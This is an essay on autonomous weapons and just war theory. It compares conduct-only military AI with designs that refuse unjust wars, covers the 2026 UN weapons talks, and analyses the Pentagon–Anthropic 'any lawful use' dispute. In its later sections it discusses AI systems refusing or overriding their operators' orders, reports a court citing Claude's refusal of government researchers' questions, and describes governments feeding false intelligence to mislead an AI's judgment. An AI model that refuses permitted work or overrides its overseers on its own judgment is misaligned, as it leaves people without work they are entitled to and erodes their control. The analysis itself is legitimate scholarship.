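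If A's defence ministry writes the drone's instructions, the drone acts on whatever permission the ministry claims. Replacing soldiers with drones could even raise *q*, because a pilot who doubts the war may refuse to fly or miss on purpose, whereas the drones would do neither.

The share would fall only if the machines judged the war independently of the state that built and instructed them. Suppose nine out of ten unjust sides would claim the permission, but 70 per cent of the time their weapons correctly judge the war unjust and don't act on the permission. Then *q* falls to 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27, and the permission does more good than harm. But the same weapons will also misjudge some just wars. If they wrongly withhold the permission from a fifth of just sides, the average good falls from 100 deaths prevented to 80. The average harm is still 0.27 × 300, or 81, so the equal ban is again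 slightly better.

The machines seem unlikely to stay independent. A's government would choose the supplier, the training data and the intelligence reports, and it could feed the drone false evidence of a massacre. An aggressor has a reason to buy weapons that never refuse, and outsiders would struggle to check what it had bought. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated during UN talks on 4 September 2026 that the text under negotiation should not oblige states to share source code or training data.

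Testing could uncover some kinds of bias. Suppose an army gives a system 200 pairs of proportionality cases. Both cases in a pair involve the same bridge, bomb and expected deaths, but the system's own side attacks in one and the enemy attacks in the other. Equal law requires the same verdict on both. If the system approves 120 of its own side's attacks and only 90 of the enemy's, then it has given different verdicts on the same relevant facts in at least 30 pairs.

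A system that approved every attack would pass this test, so the army would also have to check whether the verdicts were right. That is difficult without an agreed measure of excessive harm. The testers could use extreme cases, such as 100 civilian deaths for one truck, or compare the system with experienced military lawyers, who often disagree. Neither method would show whether the system could recognise an aggressor. To test that, they would need cases with disputed histories and dishonest governments, and most of those have no agreed answer either.

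### What remains of the case for letting the drone kill

Walzer's principle that soldiers lose their right to life by endangering others is a weak justification for killing the 12 soldiers at the bridge. They endanger A's infantry if A has any there, but if A invades with machines alone and B's army stays inside its own borders, they may endanger nobody. They can destroy A's equipment, but on Walzer's principle that isn't a reason to kill them. His point that soldiers face men in the same position as themselves doesn't apply either, because nobody is flying the drone.

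McMahan's case for the legal permission holds up better. He predicts that A would ignore a ban and would claim any permission B had, and both predictions apply to drones as well. B also still has to be free to attack A's soldiers. A ban on A's attacks would probably protect the 12 soldiers even less than it would if A used pilots, because there would be no pilots for it to influence. This weakens Rodin's objection that equal law trades away some people's protection to benefit others.

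Equal law may also help protect the 4 civilians. If every strike by A's drones were a crime, A's government would have less reason to program them to obey the rules on civilian harm. With drones, this incentive acts on the people who commission and instruct the weapons rather than on a tired airman, and it could be stronger or weaker depending on who those people are.

When a drone replaces A's crew, the reasons for equal law that concerned the crew no longer apply. Equal law spared frightened and misinformed men a murder trial, but with a drone it mainly protects officers and officials. The remaining case for equal law depends on how it affects B's people and the humans A still employs.

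States could instead forbid *both* armies to let autonomous weapons attack people. B could still fight by sending crews, much as it can fight without targeting civilians, but the ban might seriously weaken it. If A has 400,000 soldiers and B has 100,000, B may need machines to make up the difference. An equal ban could then leave the victim worse off than the aggressor.

### Can the choice of weapon make a defensive war wrong?

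Roff argues that even the victim of aggression may not go to war if it plans to fight with autonomous weapons. In her example, State A threatens State D without justification, and D would respond only with such weapons. Following Hurka, she counts only the benefits that belong to D's just cause, but all the harms that D can foresee. She expects D's weapons to make a peaceful settlement harder and to start an arms race that spreads them to other states. She concludes that the war would be disproportionate and therefore unjust.

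Revisionists think that the justice of a war affects which attacks soldiers may carry out. Roff thinks the influence also runs the other way, because the weapons a state plans to use can determine whether it may fight at all. D would have a just cause but no right to pursue it with those weapons.

Her conclusion is hard to accept in the clearest cases. If conquest by A would kill 10,000 innocent people and autonomous weapons are D's only effective defence, D's contribution to an arms race would have to be very harmful to outweigh those deaths. That contribution might be small, particularly if A or other states already use such weapons. Her argument is stronger against the first state to use them, or against a defender that could win about as easily with human soldiers.

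Other critics worry that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that countries have less reason to avoid war when fewer of their soldiers die. The philosopher Peter Asaro fears that robotic soldiers would help leaders take an unwilling nation to war, because war propaganda includes the promise of few casualties.

The moral version of this worry has good replies. A precise weapon isn't automatically a proportionate one, because proportionality depends on what the war is meant to achieve. No one can reliably calculate how the length and severity of one war will affect the next, let alone a series of future wars. The principle of last resort also needs no revision, because a government that fights before considering reasonable alternatives acts wrongly whatever weapons it has. If a president is tempted to do this because drones are cheap, the president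 is at fault.

Lawmakers also have to plan for leaders who give in to temptation. Suppose autonomous weapons reduced the deaths in each war by 30 per cent. Total deaths would still rise if the number of wars increased by more than about 43 per cent (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), and nobody knows whether it would increase that much. Equal rules of conduct don't solve this problem, which also arises from McMahan's suggestion that the expectation of limited damage made the First World War easier to start.

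NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 raised the same concern. Aircrews bombed from high altitude to reduce their own risk, and Walzer criticised the campaign for shifting too much of the danger onto civilians. Other critics argued that NATO had not gone to war as a last resort. But this is one case, and it doesn't establish that NATO would have stayed out if it had expected heavier losses.

Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic argue that preparing justly for war involves two duties. Before deploying AI-enabled weapons, a state must test them rigorously and review whether they can comply with international law. It must also develop them in ways that don't frighten other states into deploying weapons they have barely tested.

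Both duties apply before anyone knows who will be the aggressor, so states have no obvious reason to make them unequal. The second addresses the arms race that Roff fears, but it may be harder for B than for A, because a country that expects an invasion often wants its neighbours to know how well armed it is. A could also perform both duties carefully and still invade.

### The law after the November 2026 conference

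The main talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026 it agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that large differences remained despite the agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Türkiye had already stated that the wording on human judgment and control set no standard beyond existing international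 humanitarian law.

The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and decisions under the Convention require consensus. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. For now, existing IHL governs both A's drone and B's drone.

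The draft elements don't distinguish between the two drones either. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version the experts were working on that December, doesn't mention aggression, self-defence or the UN Charter. (The preamble of the 1980 Convention recalls the duty not to use force against other states, but the protocols restrict weapons in the same way for both sides.) Under the draft, IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". States may not use an autonomous weapon if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires.

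The December draft called for human judgment and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Because international law includes the Charter, this wording might have covered whether the war itself was legal. But when the group's chair presented the elements adopted in September, he described the requirement as concerning the international law that applies in armed conflict. That more naturally means the rules of conduct, though a lawyer could still argue that the Charter applies during a war.

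Inequality could also come from states' differing treaty obligations. Türkiye, which hasn't joined the first Additional Protocol, insisted in its statement that the new text's requirements apply to each state only as far as that state's existing obligations go. If B had joined the Protocol and A had not, their duties might therefore differ. The difference would depend on which treaties each side had joined, so it could just as easily favour the aggressor.

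The December draft would also make it harder to build a drone that judged for itself whether a war was just. Under the draft, states should ensure that a system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. A drone that classified A's invasion as unjust and turned back on its own would probably violate this. The provision keeps humans responsible for attacks, which has clear advantages, but it also means that the government claiming any special permission controls how the drone uses it.

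The ICRC wants two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. The other would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC argues that other targets, such as a bus carrying troops, can become civilian again before the weapon strikes. The draft that the experts' chair circulated in July 2026 contained neither rule.

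A road bridge is normally a military target only because of its use or location, so the second rule would stop both A's drone and B's drone from attacking the bridges, though either army could still send a crew to do it.

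## Should military AI follow rules of conduct only and leave the cause to political institutions?

If the laws of war treat both sides alike, an invader's drone can fight under the same rules as a defender's, but those laws don't determine whether the drone should take part in the invasion at all. A human pilot can ask himself whether the war is right. Whoever builds a military AI system has to decide whether the system should consider that question, and what it should do if it concludes that the war is wrong.

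### Three designs and one order

Suppose A's general staff orders its AI planning system to choose routes, fuel stops and 20 targets for a brigade that will cross into B at dawn the next day. In the order, the staff calls the incursion self-defence and claims that B is about to attack.

A system with a *conduct-only specification* applies the rules of conduct and never judges whether the war is justified, so it can refuse an order only because of how the army means to fight. It checks whether each target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether another method would do less harm. Suppose it rejects two of 20 targets, a hospital and a market, and plans attacks on the other 18. It would give B's army the same help with a raid into A.

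The idea is older than current AI. In the late 2000s the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check a robot's decision to fire before the weapon fired. It encoded prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement as logical constraints. The robot could fire only if its orders required the attack and the attack broke none of these constraints. None of them concerned the reason for the war. Engineers could read the governor's rules line by line, whereas developers of today's language models shape behaviour mostly through training and then have to test the result.

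Under the second design, the system also refuses when the resort to force is *manifestly* illegal. The Rome Statute offers a definition, since it limits the crime of aggression to acts that manifestly violate the UN Charter by their character, gravity and scale. The system's response to the order depends on how much it may examine. If it has to accept the government's claim of self-defence, it will help with the incursion, and it would help almost any aggressor, because governments at war routinely make that claim. If it may also consult the staff's files, it might find a month-old decree annexing the region and refuse. However, giving it more freedom to check the claim brings it closer to judging the whole case.

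Under the third design, the system judges the whole case. It considers how strong the evidence of an attack by B is, whether A had peaceful alternatives and whether the war would do more good than harm. If it estimates a 35 per cent chance that B is about to attack and refuses to take part, its designers must have decided how likely an attack has to be to justify war. They must also have decided whether the system should apply law or morality, because an intervention to stop a massacre might be just even if the Security Council hasn't authorised it.

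Neither kind of refusal gives any army an extra permission. Refusals therefore resemble Rodin's restriction on unjust combatants, and they avoid McMahan's main objection to unequal law, which is that unjust sides would claim any permissions the law gave to just ones. But a mistaken refusal could leave a country undefended.

### The case for leaving the cause out

In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) doubts that autonomous weapons could meet just war theory's requirement of a legitimate authority if they began hostilities themselves, because no human would have made the decision and it would be unclear who was responsible. A system that refuses to fight doesn't begin hostilities. But if A's army can't move without its planning system, a refusal lets a model that voters can't remove override their elected government.

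Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake. If 1,000 pilots each have an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing to fly, about 100 stay on the ground and the war goes on. If 1,000 drones run the same model and receive the same briefing, they will probably all fly or all stay on the ground.

If a military AI judges the cause of a war, A's government could use false intelligence to make its own system support the war, and an enemy could mislead such a system too. If false intelligence from A led B's system to conclude that B's government had staged the first attack, B's drones might stay on the ground while A's brigade crossed the border. False target files can also mislead a conduct-only system, but a liar has to falsify them target by target, whereas one false story about how the war began affects every mission.

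The rules of conduct are also usually clearer than the rules on when to go to war. A camera can often show whether an object is a tank, but judging whether an enemy was about to attack requires knowing its intentions. As Dill points out, the secret documents that reveal them may not emerge for 20 years. The advantage in clarity is limited, though, because there is no agreed measure of excessive civilian harm.

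### What the division of labour assumes

Conduct-only design depends on a moral division of labour, in which political leaders judge whether the war is justified and those who fight it judge only how they fight. Similarly, a pharmacist fills a prescription without repeating the diagnosis, because the doctor has trained for years and can lose her licence. If anyone could write prescriptions, the pharmacist would have to ask more questions.

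If A's president has closed the parliament and jailed the newspaper editors, nobody independent will have examined the claim of self-defence before the order reaches the planning system. The system would be relying on a judgment the president made in his own favour.

Phillips expects little abuse because he thinks the states able to build autonomous weapons are large, stable democracies with abundant oversight and an immense bureaucracy around them. His description leaves out Russia and China, and even a democracy can reduce its oversight. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI, and orders agencies to speed up adoption.

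Human soldiers have never entirely stopped judging the cause, and some have refused to fight in wars they thought wrong. A leader who needs 100,000 people to carry out an invasion has to persuade or frighten most of them. Few refuse, but fear of refusals may deter some leaders from ordering an invasion, though we can't count how often this happens. Machines that follow only rules of conduct wouldn't refuse to fight because the cause was wrong, so a government could get more obedience from them than it ever got from people.

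Even a system that leaves the cause to others can influence their decision. Regan and Davidovic point out that when a human makes the final decision to fire, the machine's earlier contribution can strongly shape how that person understands the situation. The same could happen in A's cabinet if an AI summary of troop movements persuaded ministers that B was about to attack.

A conduct-only system should therefore still report facts that count against the government's claim. It could tell the staff that satellite images show no unusual movement in B, store that report where a parliament or court could later read it, and then plan the 18 attacks. This would help a government that had made an honest mistake, but it wouldn't stop one that knew its claim was false.

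### How many unjust orders would refusals stop?

Suppose governments give AI systems 100 orders, 30 of which serve unjust wars. A system that refuses 80 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the other 70 stops 24 unjust orders and wrongly refuses 7 just ones. A system that follows only rules of conduct would never refuse an order on the ground that the war was unjust. If stopping an unjust order prevents one unit of harm, the refusals do more good than harm as long as stopping a just order causes less than about 3.4 units (24/7).

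If only 5 of the 100 orders were unjust, the same system would stop 4 of them and wrongly refuse 9 or 10 of the 95 just ones. Right and wrong refusals would be equal in number if about 11 orders in 100 were unjust. So a state that rarely fights unjust wars has little to gain from a system that refuses.

A state that often fights unjust wars has a reason to retrain the system. If the state retrains it to refuse only 20 per cent of unjust orders, the system stops 6 of the 30. Wrongful refusals may fall by the same proportion, from 7 to about 2.

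Not all governments would retrain their systems, and those that did would probably give most of the unjust orders. Suppose they give 25 of the 30 unjust orders and 20 of the 70 just ones.

| | Orders | Unjust orders stopped | Just orders wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that retrain | 25 unjust, 20 just | 5 | 0.5 |
| Governments that don't | 5 unjust, 50 just | 4 | 5 |
| All | 30 unjust, 70 just | 9 | 5.5 |

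The refusals now do more good than harm only if wrongly stopping a just order does less than about 1.6 units of harm. Most of that harm falls on governments that did not modify their systems, and those governments would also be at a disadvantage against enemies whose machines never refuse.

The second design would make fewer mistakes. If it refused only the 6 most blatant unjust orders and one just order, the ratio would be 6 to 1. But an owner could retrain that system too. All these figures also assume that a refused order is not carried out. A's staff officers planned invasions before they had AI, so they might do the work themselves and delay the invasion by only a few days.

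### What American policy requires

The United States has published more of its policy on this than most military powers have. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. Senior officials must review a weapon before anyone develops or deploys it, unless it is exempt, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego describes procedures meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, let people terminate their use and resist manipulation. A weapon used in a war of aggression could still meet all these conditions.

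In June 2026 NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It also requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The retraining in the example would be one way to do that. Under NSPM-11, companies must not be able to disable a system that American forces depend on or prevent its use.

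One phrase in NSPM-11 could support the second design. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority to accomplish a "lawful objective", and conquering a neighbour is not a lawful objective under the UN Charter. But the memorandum mentions neither aggression nor the Charter, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce in court.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

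The American AI company Anthropic has supplied its language model, Claude, to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their dispute. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for tasks such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) says they had 180 days to do so.

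Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. Hegseth nevertheless accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

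A veto over wars would require something like the second or third design. Anthropic's two restrictions applied whatever a war was for. American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. They also used it in the conflict with Iran, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The restrictions did not depend on whether the UN Charter permitted either operation.

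The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

After Anthropic refused the clause, the government excluded it from defence work as a "supply chain risk". In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused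 to answer researchers' questions at a government agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges also held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even though the company couldn't alter the model after deployment.

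Under the appeals court's reasoning, a system trained to refuse illegal invasions would clearly be a risk. But a conduct-only system that rejected the hospital on A's target list would also be refusing to cooperate during an operation. The court's reasoning could therefore discourage developers from building in refusals that the laws of war require. The ruling may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

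### Is a war of aggression a "lawful use"?

Read literally, "any lawful use" excludes aggression, because the United States has ratified the UN Charter and the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law. But in 1989 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that, as a matter of domestic law, the president may authorise actions abroad that conflict with the Charter's ban on force. Government lawyers who followed that advice could call an operation lawful even though it violated the Charter.

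The rules of conduct are better established in American law than the rules on going to war. Federal law makes war crimes an offence, and a court martial can try a soldier who shoots prisoners, but no federal statute makes aggression a crime. American courts also usually decline to rule on whether a president's use of force is legal. So an "any lawful use" clause is likely to work much like a conduct-only specification, even if the developer interprets it differently.

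The government also controls some of the law the clause depends on. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules at any time. According to OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, OpenAI, a rival developer, accepted the clause but claimed that its contract contained the same two restrictions Anthropic wanted. Its national security lead said the company meant the law as it stood at the time of the contract. Tying the contract to that law might preserve an existing rule on surveillance, but it wouldn't settle who decides whether a war is self-defence.

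Developers also publish specifications of how their models should behave. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec listed war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity among the harms its models should never facilitate. The list didn't mention aggression, but it gave only examples and wasn't exhaustive.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to the second design. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Its tests of legitimacy include whether people gain power by a fair process and remain answerable to courts and a free press. A model can often answer these questions about institutions from public information, without having to know B's secret intentions. But the constitution was written for Anthropic's general-access models, and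 the Pentagon used a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov.

### Who else could make the judgment?

A developer could judge the customer before supplying a system. This judgment would be cruder than one about a particular war but harder to manipulate with a forged report, because A's past wars and the independence of its courts are largely public record. It would have to come before deployment. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model, so a developer in that position wouldn't know about the order to cross the border at dawn.

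A refusal to supply also achieves little if a competitor steps in. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that suppliers commonly restrict how customers may use their technology, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. NSPM-11 makes switching suppliers easier by directing agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors.

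A developer could instead make exceptions case by case. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If such a call concerned whether a war was just, a company executive would have to decide within minutes, probably with less information than the generals, and with no public mandate.

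A legislature has the mandate to decide, and its decision could be built into the system. A's planning system might help defend A's own territory without conditions, but support cross-border operations beyond 48 hours only after parliament had voted to authorise them and released a code. The system would then have to verify a code, which is far easier than judging B's intentions. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 is similar in that it generally gives a president 60 days to obtain authorisation from Congress before he must withdraw American forces from hostilities.

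Parliaments approve unjust wars too, and A's president could order engineers to remove the check. But they would have to remove it deliberately, and an inspector could discover that it was gone. If they weakened a model's judgment through retraining, outsiders might never notice.

Legislators mostly ask about the weapons. In June 2026, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth what he would do to reduce the risks if a new version of Directive 3000.09 compressed testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. These questions are important, but a government could answer them all well and still use the weapons to invade another country.

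The senior officials who review weapons under the directive are in a similar position. An official who approves a planning system in March can judge whether it works, but he can't judge an order that A's government will give in October. A second sign-off at the start of each operation would solve this timing problem. Before the system planned anything across the border, a named minister would have to certify in writing that the operation was lawful under the UN Charter and state the evidence. A's minister would probably sign, but he would know that a court might read the document. The special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine can try only leaders, and a signed certificate would help prosecutors in a court like that identify them.
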